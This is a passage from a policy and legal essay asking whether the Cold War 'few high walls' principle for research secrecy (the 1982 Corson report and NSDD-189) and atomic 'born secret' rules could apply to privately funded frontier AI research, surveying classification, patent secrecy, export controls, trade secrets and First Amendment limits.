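# Whether the "few high walls" principle fits privately developed frontier AI

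## The 1982 Corson report and the 1985 directive NSDD-189

The "few high walls" principle for secrecy in American science is to guard a small number of sensitive areas strictly and leave everything else open. It dates from the last decade of the Cold War and concerns federally funded research. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after its panel's chairman, provided the reasoning. President Ronald Reagan made a simpler version official in *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189.

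Private companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, largely with their own money, and some writers want the government to keep that work secret, as it does nuclear weapons design. The alternative is to apply the older, more open rule to AI. Neither the panel nor Reagan's staff wrote for such a case, so whether the rule fits AI depends largely on what exactly they decided and what they assumed.

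### The worry of 1982

US intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union was systematically collecting Western technology and using it in weapons, eroding the American military lead. Officials in the new Reagan administration wanted to bar most foreigners from sensitive research at universities as well as companies. University leaders feared that such controls would damage the science that lead depended on.

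The dispute was already affecting ordinary scientific work. Dale Corson's *What price security?* (1983) recounts that the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers pulled from an optical engineering conference in San Diego a few days before it opened, though it later looked likely to clear many of them for publication. Wallerstein's *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"* (2003) recalls that alarm among university presidents led the academies to set up the panel, which he staffed. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, led its 19 members. Members from outside academia included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense and four executives from high-technology firms. All members had security clearances, six received briefings at the highest level, and the panel reached its conclusions unanimously.

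### Security by accomplishment

The National Academies panel agreed with the intelligence agencies that the leakage was real and that a substantial part of it had harmed the United States, but it disagreed about the source. Among the cases of serious loss that it examined, officials showed it no documented example that came directly from open scientific communication. The damage came through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third parties. The panel acknowledged that this did not prove open science had leaked nothing important, and noted that the Soviet Union had every intention of exploiting universities. It attributed the small effect to the conservatism of Soviet weapons designers and to secrecy inside the Soviet system, which made it hard for a finding that reached a Soviet scientist to reach the people designing missiles.

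The panel also weighed the disadvantages of secrecy. Open publication exposes errors to the best critics anywhere and lets researchers build on the newest results. Methods invented for one problem turn out to solve another. Good researchers and students avoid fields that the government restricts, and the fields it most wants to restrict are those that matter most to the military. The panel's favourite example was the transistor. American firms shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited that sharing with much of the later US superiority in electronics and computing.

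Secrecy also gains less time than its advocates suppose. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology, so even perfect American controls would have closed only one of many channels. The most important fact about a technology, in the panel's view, is probably that it exists, because once one country has shown that something works, other governments can fund their own programmes with confidence.

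From this the panel drew its central recommendation, "security by accomplishment," which meant staying safe by staying ahead. The panel conceded that new findings would reach adversaries but expected American industry to turn them into working technology sooner. A footnote acknowledged that some people had argued the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and might therefore get new ideas into hardware faster. The panel had not been able to look into this. The strategy depends on the leader absorbing new knowledge faster than its rivals, and the panel left that premise partly unexamined.

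The panel made one large exception to its relaxed view, for what it called know-how. Published science rarely has a direct military use, but a "recipe", the sequence of practical steps that turns a principle into a manufactured product, can be very valuable. Know-how is hard to convey in writing, and people learn it by working beside those who have it. The panel therefore worried about a foreign visitor who spent a year in a laboratory, but hardly at all about one who only toured it. Two decades later, Wallerstein called this the panel's critical point: with a few exceptions, it was more important to protect the knowledge needed to design and build weapons than any single component.

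### Three classes of research and four criteria

The National Academies panel sorted university research into three classes. It recommended no limits on access or communication for by far the largest class, which included both basic and applied research. It said a small amount should be classified, meaning that the government formally marks it secret and lets only people with security clearances see it. The third class was a narrow "gray area" where the panel thought some restriction made sense but classification did not.

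Four criteria decide whether research leaves the open class at all, and a technology has to meet every one of them:

- It is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It has direct military uses that one can identify, or else it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term. (The executive summary has the slightly looser word "benefit".)
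- The United States is its only source, or the other possible sources are friendly nations whose controls are just as secure.

In the National Academies panel's compiled recommendations, the four criteria are the threshold for any restriction, not only for the gray area. Research that meets all four is a candidate for classification if it will also demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Research that meets all four but does not warrant classification falls in the gray area.

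Two examples show how much research the test was meant to leave open. Monoclonal antibodies, proteins that bind to a single chosen target, were a fast-moving field in 1982, but the panel saw no way for them to produce a significant military advance. The science of aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but it was mature and changed slowly. The panel's example of a gray area was the part of microelectronics where university work on integrated circuits was merging into the process technology used to make chips.

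Even for gray-area university research, the Corson report allowed only two measures, both to be written into the research contract. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in the project it was funding. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when the author sent them to a journal, with 60 days to seek changes but no power to order them. The report acknowledged that the government remained a powerful negotiator, since it could always classify the work or cancel the contract. The panel rejected export controls for this research, meaning the rules that require a licence before certain goods or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. It found them vague and poorly suited to lectures and seminars, whereas a contract gives the researcher advance notice.

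All of this advice was about universities. The panel concentrated on them because they combine research with teaching and had never built the access controls that companies use. It concentrated on government-supported work because it expected the security problems to arise there. Corson thought that much of the report applied equally to basic research in industry, but he wrote that there were important questions about industry "that we have not addressed at all", such as how to treat communication within a company that has laboratories abroad. He regretted that he could not help and suggested a new study group with different members.

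### Where the phrase came from

The "few high walls" slogan came after the policy. The words "walls" and "fences" do not appear in the Corson report's executive summary, chapter of general conclusions or compiled recommendations, or in NSDD-189. The panel's closest wording was its advice that whatever must be secret "should be classified strictly and guarded carefully".

The image appears in a 1990 statement by President George H. W. Bush's press secretary, which announced that the United States would seek a shorter list of goods barred from export to the Soviet bloc and described the plan as "higher fences around fewer goods". The phrase was already in quotation marks, so it may well be older. By 1995 the image had been applied to secrets. That year the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* urged the department to build "high fences around narrow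 areas" of nuclear information, also in quotation marks and without a source. Ten years later, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* listed nearly the same words as a general principle alongside support for NSDD-189. Later writers changed "fences" to "walls" and applied the image to the directive itself.

No one can therefore be named with confidence as the author of "few high walls", but the evidence found so far suggests that the phrase comes from the vocabulary of export control in the 1990s. Scientists sometimes use the wall metaphor critically. The AAU, an association of American research universities, has quoted with approval a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that opposed measures that would "wall off particular areas of fundamental research".

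### NSDD-189 clause by clause

Reagan's directive is dated 21 September 1985, and the White House (1985) announced it on 27 September. It is very short, with a single paragraph of policy after a statement of purpose and some background.

NSDD-189 covers information produced in federally funded fundamental research "at colleges, universities, and laboratories". Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist of IBM, welcomed this wording in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) because it did not single out universities. He read it as covering open research in corporate laboratories "in principle", although "federally-funded" qualifies the whole phrase, including "laboratories".

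NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research, along with industrial development, design, production and product utilization, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Whether research counts as fundamental therefore depends on whether people in that line of work normally publish, regardless of how dangerous a result might be.

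NSDD-189 sets the policy that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Where national security does require control, the mechanism is classification. The directive drops the Corson report's gray area, along with its four criteria and 60-day review, so federally funded fundamental research is either classified or unrestricted.

Each agency has to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and has to review its awards periodically afterwards. Deciding before the award protects researchers, because a university that will not do secret work can decline the money. After the award, research can become classified only if a periodic review leads to that outcome.

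The last sentence forbids any restriction on the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

### The loophole

Those closing words soon drew criticism. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, described the exception as a loophole for "shaking the reins of control". Its main evidence was a memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information under existing laws, and it did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using that power.

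Branscomb had noticed the same thing a few months earlier. In his Physics Today column he called the clause a second, "more subtle" way out for agencies, besides classification. He identified the relevant laws as the statute behind the arms export regulations and the Export Administration Act, which covers civilian technology with military uses. He thought everything would depend on how the Commerce Department rewrote its export rules for research.

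The directive needed some such clause because a president cannot cancel an act of Congress by directive. The memorandum gives better grounds for complaint, because it shows what the administration chose to emphasize. Still, both commentators were writing about a power that agencies might use, and neither cited a case of an agency using it under the new directive. The 1982 panel had asked the government to use contracts rather than export controls to restrict gray-area university research. Oddly, the directive dropped the contractual approach and left the export statutes in place.

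The exception later grew. A June 2008 Pentagon memorandum reaffirmed NSDD-189 for research under Defense Department contracts. According to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, it ruled out restrictions on unclassified results unless required by "statute, regulation, or Executive Order". A president can issue an executive order without Congress having to pass a statute.

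### What the rule takes for granted

NSDD-189 depends on the government paying for the research. The award is the moment at which an agency must decide, and the wish for the money is what makes a researcher accept the decision. Without a grant, there is no such moment and no such bargain. (Nuclear weapons information is the great exception, since the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as born secret.)

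NSDD-189 depends just as much on researchers who want to publish. University scientists build careers on publication, so their results come out if the government does nothing. Officials therefore had only to pick the few exceptions and leave the rest unrestricted. When researchers prefer to keep their work private, the same restraint produces secrecy. The directive has no remedy for that, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research.

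Finally, military use has to be distant enough and clear enough for an official to judge it before the work begins. The National Academies panel thought that basic research might lead to applications in perhaps 10 to 20 years, often in unexpected ways, and it counted a short path from discovery to use as a warning sign. Wallerstein described a similar rule of thumb, used informally since the Cold War, that the shorter the gap between new knowledge and its application, the greater the chance that dangerous know-how will leak. Corson admitted that this judgement was hard to make in advance even for contract work, because "one never knows what is going to happen". It has probably become harder. In a study for the National Science Foundation, reported by the American Institute of Physics, JASON upheld the Reagan-era policy but observed that advanced military technology increasingly starts in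 the civilian sector. An official who looks for military projects among grant applications will miss such technology.

### Four terms from AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Such a model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. It stops being a frontier model once better ones overtake it. In 1982, many leaders of technology firms made a related point to the Corson panel, asking that controls on a technology end promptly once it was no longer state of the art.

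Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The model passes its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights set how strongly each value counts at each step. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. This can take enormous computing power, but the result is a file, and anyone who has it, along with modest code and suitable hardware, can run the model without repeating the training. In this respect weights are nearly the opposite of the know-how that worried the Corson panel, because a thief can use them without an apprenticeship.

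Training methods are the algorithms, recipes and engineering knowledge used to make a model, including how to choose and clean the data, how to arrange the computation across thousands of chips, and which settings work and which waste time. Companies that keep these private call them algorithmic secrets. They come much closer to the panel's idea of a recipe. But some of them fit in a published paper or a few lines of code and will spread as easily as any other scientific result, while others depend mainly on the engineers' experience.

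An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model for their own purposes. Open weights do not imply open research. A company may release the weights but say little about the data and methods behind them, or it may publish a method in detail but keep the weights on its own servers.

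## What the legal texts say about privately funded AI research

Suppose an AI company, using only its own money, discovers a training method that cuts the computing power a frontier model needs by 90 percent. The company can publish the method, patent it or keep it secret. Publishing it would help foreign rivals a great deal, so officials in Washington might well want the company to keep it secret. As of October 2026, they have no general legal power to stop the company from publishing the method, and almost none to make the company keep it secret.

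### Why NSDD-189 does not cover the company

NSDD-189 covers only research that is both federally funded and fundamental, and the company's work is neither. No federal agency paid for the method, and a company that keeps its training recipes secret is doing proprietary research, which the White House definition excludes.

Some corporate research could count as fundamental. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models, in 2017. A laboratory that publishes routinely could argue that its research meets the definition, but the directive would not cover that research without federal funding. If a university professor had developed the transformer under a National Science Foundation grant, the directive would have applied, and she could have published it unless the agency classified the work.

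NSDD-189 restrains federal agencies and gives them no power over anyone, including companies outside its scope. Those companies lack the directive's promise that agencies will leave unclassified results alone, but any duty of secrecy would have to come from another law.

### The directive in 2026

No president has withdrawn NSDD-189. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the directive "still-current" but describes growing pressure on it, mostly through conditions on federal money. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, led agencies to collect more information from the universities they fund and to require research security programmes at them. The National Science Foundation now restricts awards to people and institutions with ties to certain foreign talent recruitment programmes.

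The Pentagon has gone further, with new security measures for the fundamental research it funds. Giordano and DiEuliis welcomed them in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense* (January 2026). The defence authorisation act for 2026 also limits Pentagon money for fundamental research done with certain academic institutions, according to the AAU. Congress left out a proposal to make universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs.

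The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) continues in this direction. Its main text does not mention NSDD-189. It endorses an open research environment and tells agencies to reduce over-classification, which keeps useful experts out of government work. It also calls for a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military firms. For funded research more broadly, it calls for automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some projects.

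The strategy, released on 17 August, guides federally funded research, as MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* explains. Its list of critical technologies includes foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that companies adapt to many uses. The list guides where agencies concentrate their own programmes and imposes no requirements on private developers.

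The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* criticises this approach. It argues that NSPM-33 protects the government's money from people but does not protect research or ideas from foreign appropriation, and that policy should shift towards the private sector, which it describes as the source of most patented or sensitive technologies. This is a policy argument, and its description of the private sector is broad, but it identifies a real limit of research security policy, because conditions attached to grants don't reach companies that never apply for them.

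### The order on classification

President Barack Obama set the current rules for most classified information in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). No later president appears to have replaced it. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it.
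- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official judges that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The tenfold method could easily satisfy three of these conditions. An official with the right authority could call it a technological matter relating to national security and describe how a rival military might use it. It fails the second condition, because the company owns the method and did not produce it for the government. Nor is the method under government "control", which the order defines as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy's purpose as protecting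 "government-held information".

A government contract could change the answer. If the Pentagon had paid for the method, the company would have produced it "for" the government. The White House order also requires contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees who create information they believe requires classification to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This clause probably does not reach everything invented by a company that holds some federal contract, because it governs how people without classification authority should handle such information and does not remove the condition about government ownership, production or control.

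*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers take part voluntarily. The agencies can keep their own benchmarks and findings secret, but that does not make a developer's training recipe theirs. According to RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. That limit applies only to the June order, and a later president could issue a different one.

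The White House order of 2009 limits what officials may classify even when the government owns the information, and these limits would matter for AI. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". A technique that makes training cheaper helps a maker of customer service software as much as it helps an army. Officials must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, though this provision gives nobody a right to go to court.

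A president could delete the ownership condition, since it comes from an executive order. But an executive order directs the executive branch, and any penalty for a private company that published its own discovery would still need a basis in statute. Congress provided that basis for nuclear weapons information but has not done so for AI.

### If the company seeks a patent

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which remains in force as part of the federal patent code, covers private inventions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that a 1917 law already let the Commissioner of Patents designate certain privately developed patents as secret.

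Under the 1951 act, the Patent Office screens patent applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. This applies even if the government did not fund the invention and has no other claim to it. An order lasts up to a year, or longer in wartime or a national emergency, and the government can renew it. An applicant who disobeys can lose the right to a patent, and wilful disclosure can bring a fine or up to two years in prison. The applicant can claim compensation for damage the order causes.

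If the company applied for a patent on the tenfold method, the government could both stop it from publishing and require it to keep the method secret. But the act doesn't cover a company that never files an application. The company could also publish first and apply later, since US law generally gives inventors a year after their own publication to file. By then, a secrecy order would have little left to protect.

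AI companies also have commercial reasons to avoid patenting training methods. A patent discloses the method to every competitor, including those in countries where the patent has no force. Infringement happens inside a rival's data centre, where the patent holder may never detect it. Courts have also made abstract mathematical methods hard to patent. The Patent Office may therefore never receive an application for the method a government would most like to keep secret.

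### Export rules and the effect of publishing

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" goods and technical knowledge, which have both civilian and military uses. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national at its office in California, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The company may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can work on a project.

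The regulations exclude published information, which anyone may obtain and pass on freely, and posting a paper on a public website is enough to qualify. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. The definition of fundamental research that Mayer Brown quotes resembles the one in Reagan's NSDD-189 but adds the condition that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". It applies regardless of who paid for the research, so open research at a private laboratory can qualify although NSDD-189 would not cover it.

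Universities can easily lose this protection. Stanford's guidance for its staff, *Fundamental Research* (2021), warns that research no longer qualifies if there are limits on publishing its results or on foreign nationals' access to them. Export problems can also arise if the main research takes place abroad, or if foreign participants need confidential technical information from a company.

If the company posts the tenfold method online, the export rules no longer apply and anyone may read it, including a Chinese military laboratory, but if it keeps the method private, the rules do apply and it may need a licence to share it with a single foreign employee. Whether it needs one depends on the technology, the person's nationality and institutional affiliation, and the intended use. A general training technique probably does not match any specific entry on the Commerce Department's control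 list. In that case, most transfers would need no licence, although sanctions and rules on military use could still block some.

The current export rules therefore do not stop the company from publishing, but they can require it to keep the method from certain foreigners for as long as it chooses not to publish. This makes sense if, as the Corson panel assumed, open science does little direct harm and know-how passed on in private does more, but it works badly if a published paper can convey the dangerous knowledge.

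These exclusions are easier to change than a statute, because they are in the Commerce Department's own regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the department's rules from the usual public notice and comment requirement. The department could try to remove AI training methods from the exclusions, and in 2025 it tried to require licences for some model weights. Mayer Brown expects that concern about universities could lead to stricter export controls. But a rule requiring a licence to publish a method would restrict speech in advance, and the company could challenge it in court.

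### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects the method as long as the company keeps it private. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue in federal court when someone steals or wrongfully discloses a secret. A trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft a crime, with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Both laws would cover a tenfold improvement in training that the company had properly guarded.

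The company decides how strictly to guard its secret. It can restrict the code to a few engineers, log access and require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. It can also stop its researchers from publishing, and an investor or business partner might require this by contract. But neither act obliges the company to keep its secret. It has to take "reasonable steps" only if it wants legal protection, and it may choose to publish at any time.

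The law also deliberately leaves openings in the wall. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a competitor who works out the same method may use and publish it. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs may not take documents or reveal secrets, but she keeps her skill and judgement. If the tenfold method is a few lines she remembers, it will be hard to prove that her new employer did not find it independently.

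Trade secret law does not produce the pattern of secrecy that the Corson panel recommended. The panel wanted officials to choose a few areas to restrict according to the military harm that disclosure would cause, but companies decide what to keep secret according to its commercial value. A company may therefore keep a harmless technique secret because it saves money and still publish a dangerous result for the prestige.

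### Would courts allow the government to classify AI research?

A government that wanted to require secrecy would need a new legal instrument. Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how US courts would treat one. Both organisations are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy. They would presumably like the legal obstacles to be small, which gives their account of those obstacles some extra weight. Their paper is still a prediction, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or ruled on the output of language models.

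The first obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of speech. It clearly covers academic research, and Mark and Scher think it probably covers commercial research too, perhaps more weakly. An order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Classifying information is not by itself a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had already classified its history of the Vietnam War when the *New York Times* obtained a copy. The restraint came when the government asked judges to stop the newspaper from printing it, and the government lost.

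The government could instead wait and prosecute, but prosecutors often avoid trials over secrets because the evidence may reveal more secrets. This gives the government a reason to act before publication, when its legal burden is highest. According to Mark and Scher, it must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think an AI case could meet that standard only with hard evidence, and in September 2025 they saw none comparable to the demonstrated power of the atomic bomb.

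The tenfold method shows how demanding this requirement is. Publishing the method would make training cheaper for everyone, but harm would follow only if someone then trained a dangerous model and misused it. A court could accept that such harm was likely and still find the damage neither direct nor immediate.

There are good reasons to doubt this pessimism. The phrase about direct and immediate damage comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which only one other justice joined. The court's own short opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden, but did not define the burden in those words. Courts have also been willing to defer to the government on national security. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, a federal judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the case ended before a higher court could review it. In *Holder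 v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States.

Mark and Scher use *Holder* to defend licensing the release of AI models, which they see as much easier to justify than classifying research. But the reasoning could also support a narrow secrecy law, such as one covering a few named techniques with a documented link to weapons, though it would do little to support a law that made AI research secret in general. Here constitutional law favors narrow restrictions, as the "few high walls" principle does, because the fewer things the government tries to suppress, the better its chance of winning in court.

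The obstacle may also matter less in practice than in theory, because only someone who wants to publish has a reason to sue. A company that already keeps its best methods private might welcome a law that required its rivals to do the same. The likely plaintiffs would be universities and developers of open-weight models.

### Training methods, code and weights

Any such law would also have to specify what it covers. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. People write algorithms in languages such as Python, and read, teach and debate them, but they don't discuss a model's trillions of weights individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which in their reading the appeals court in the *Bernstein* encryption case declined to treat as protected speech.

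One objection, which they acknowledge, is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional parts are harder to separate from its expressive ones than those of an ordinary machine. Another is that researchers release weights so that others can check their claims and study how the model works. These researchers see the file as part of a scientific publication, even if nobody reads it number by number. The objections don't show that a court would protect weights, but they suggest that the comparison with object code may not settle the question.

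The protection for algorithms is also weaker than it sounds. Courts have often accepted that code may be speech but upheld restrictions on it because of what the code does. Mark and Scher cite decisions that upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, a registration requirement for sellers of automated trading advice, and limits on files for making untraceable guns. The same reasoning could apply to a training algorithm, since running it on enough chips produces a model.

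If courts follow this reasoning, the company would have its strongest claim over a paper that explains the tenfold method in words, a weaker claim over working code, and the weakest over the weights of a model trained with the method. This suits a government mainly worried about theft or release of finished models, but it makes it harder for a government to stop ideas from spreading, because courts would give the most protection to the clearest explanation of an idea.

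### The need for an act of Congress

Even secrecy rules that satisfied the First Amendment would need legal authority. Mark and Scher argue that no agency has the power to classify private AI research and that only Congress can grant it. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a climate rule that would have restructured the electricity market. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so a secrecy regime for the field would almost certainly qualify as a major question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

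Mark and Scher find no suitable power in the obvious alternative, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Joe Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked. The act lets the government have its own orders filled first, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. The government might use the last power to make a company report a large training run, but that would not oblige the company to keep its methods secret. The hoarding power is a poor fit because anyone who has model weights can copy them, so they are hardly scarce. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress designed the act to increase supply, and that using it to restrict release or research invites litigation.

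Mark and Scher also give a practical reason for new legislation. Before a major rule takes effect, White House reviewers may spend up to 90 days on the draft, the public usually gets another 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take 90 more. Paperwork rules for collecting information from companies can add up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions from these requirements into the law, because a rule covering a specific training technique could otherwise take effect after developers had moved on to a better one.

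These arguments have limits. No court has tested the objection to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, because nobody challenged it before Trump revoked the order. It is also disputed whether the major questions doctrine applies with full force to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court had not used it in that field. Mark and Scher themselves note that rules concerning military or foreign affairs can skip public comment. Congress has also already given the executive substantial powers over exports and patent applications.

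The last reply is the strongest, but it supports some controls better than others. Existing export law gives the government a plausible way to stop the company from privately sending its method to a foreign laboratory, but no comparable basis for making the method secret among Americans within the United States. When Congress wanted that kind of secrecy for nuclear weapons, it passed the Atomic Energy Act, whose definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on their design and manufacture, including data that a private person produces at her own expense.

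## Atomic secrecy as a historical case

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear information is secret from its creation. No other American law has an equivalent of this "born secret" rule, and some writers now want Congress to copy it for AI. But the officials who applied the rule doubted for years whether it covered privately funded research, and private companies fund most frontier AI development.

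The fullest record of their doubts is the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a study by Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Energy Department. The committee withheld its conclusions about the act because important court papers had not arrived in time, so the report is more useful as a source of facts than as an assessment of the act.

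### Secrecy before the law

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret before the government did. After German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, urged colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group. By 1940 American physicists were holding back papers, and that June a committee of scientists began reviewing fission papers before publication. It planned to publish the withheld papers later under their original dates so that the authors would keep the credit. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee had suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit.

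One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if the American paper had been published. Nobody can know that, but the episode is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter. It also shows private researchers restricting a narrow set of results without legal compulsion.

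Secrecy about fission research drew Soviet attention to it. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building a uranium bomb.

The wartime Manhattan Project was much stricter. Its "compartmentalization" rules gave each person only the information needed for his task. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that these barriers had kept scientists from seeing how to produce enough bomb material, and that without them the United States would probably have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. This is a very large claim from a fierce critic of the system, but Quist also finds that compartmentalization significantly delayed the project at least once.

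### How information is born secret

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill on atomic energy, introduced in December 1945, would have kept much of the science open. It separated basic scientific information, including the results scientists could achieve, from the techniques for achieving them, and would have restricted only the techniques. The Corson panel made a similar distinction in 1982, when it worried more about know-how than about published science.

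Senators gave up the distinction between basic science and technical information in the spring of 1946. According to Quist, they found it difficult to say where one ended and the other began. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada had also made them more cautious. They instead created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) or using it to generate power. The definition left out only data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, decided it could safely publish.

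Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, without the official decision that an ordinary government secret requires. A private physicist's notes on a new weapon design are secret before any official knows they exist. Hewlett wrote that the commission applied the doctrine even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

Congress rewrote the act in 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. It added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data and left the rest of the definition largely unchanged. Companies could obtain access permits to use some categories of Restricted Data if they followed the commission's security rules and their staff passed background investigations. The permit regulations, *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* in the Code of Federal Regulations, were still in force in July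 2026.

The Atomic Energy Commission declassified whole subjects as well as individual documents. In August 1948 it opened mathematics, instruments and most research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Its general manager, K. E. Fields, told Congress in 1956 that once the commission had opened a subject, later discoveries in it were unclassified from the start. What counts as "born secret" therefore depends on a changing list of open subjects, and outsiders may find it hard to know what is secret at a given time.

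Declassification is also hard to reverse. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, told Congress in 1980 that he doubted the department could make properly declassified information Restricted Data again. A related problem arose with Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. This category holds information, mostly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have removed from the stricter Restricted Data category. Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in 2011 for power to move some weapon design information back, which the law did not then allow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Congress has continued to protect Restricted Data through the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025),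 which requires the Energy Department to check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them.

Under the 1954 act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. By 1980 the maximum for that offence was life, and someone who merely had reason to believe that the data would be used in this way could get ten years. The government may also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. In 1980, however, Energy Department witnesses conceded that the act did not forbid private citizens from merely possessing Restricted Data, and that nobody could require them to submit it for clearance. Citizens did have to report any invention useful for producing or using atomic energy, unless they applied for a patent on it. No one could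 patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons.

### Private centrifuges and lasers

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention private research. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, and suggested removing the doubt by adding a few words to the law, such as "whatever the source or origin". The commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

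During the 1950s the gap had little practical effect. Every company that worked with Restricted Data had signed a contract or a permit, so its duty of secrecy came from an agreement it had made. Companies accepted the commission's rules to get government data, much as universities would later accept conditions on grants.

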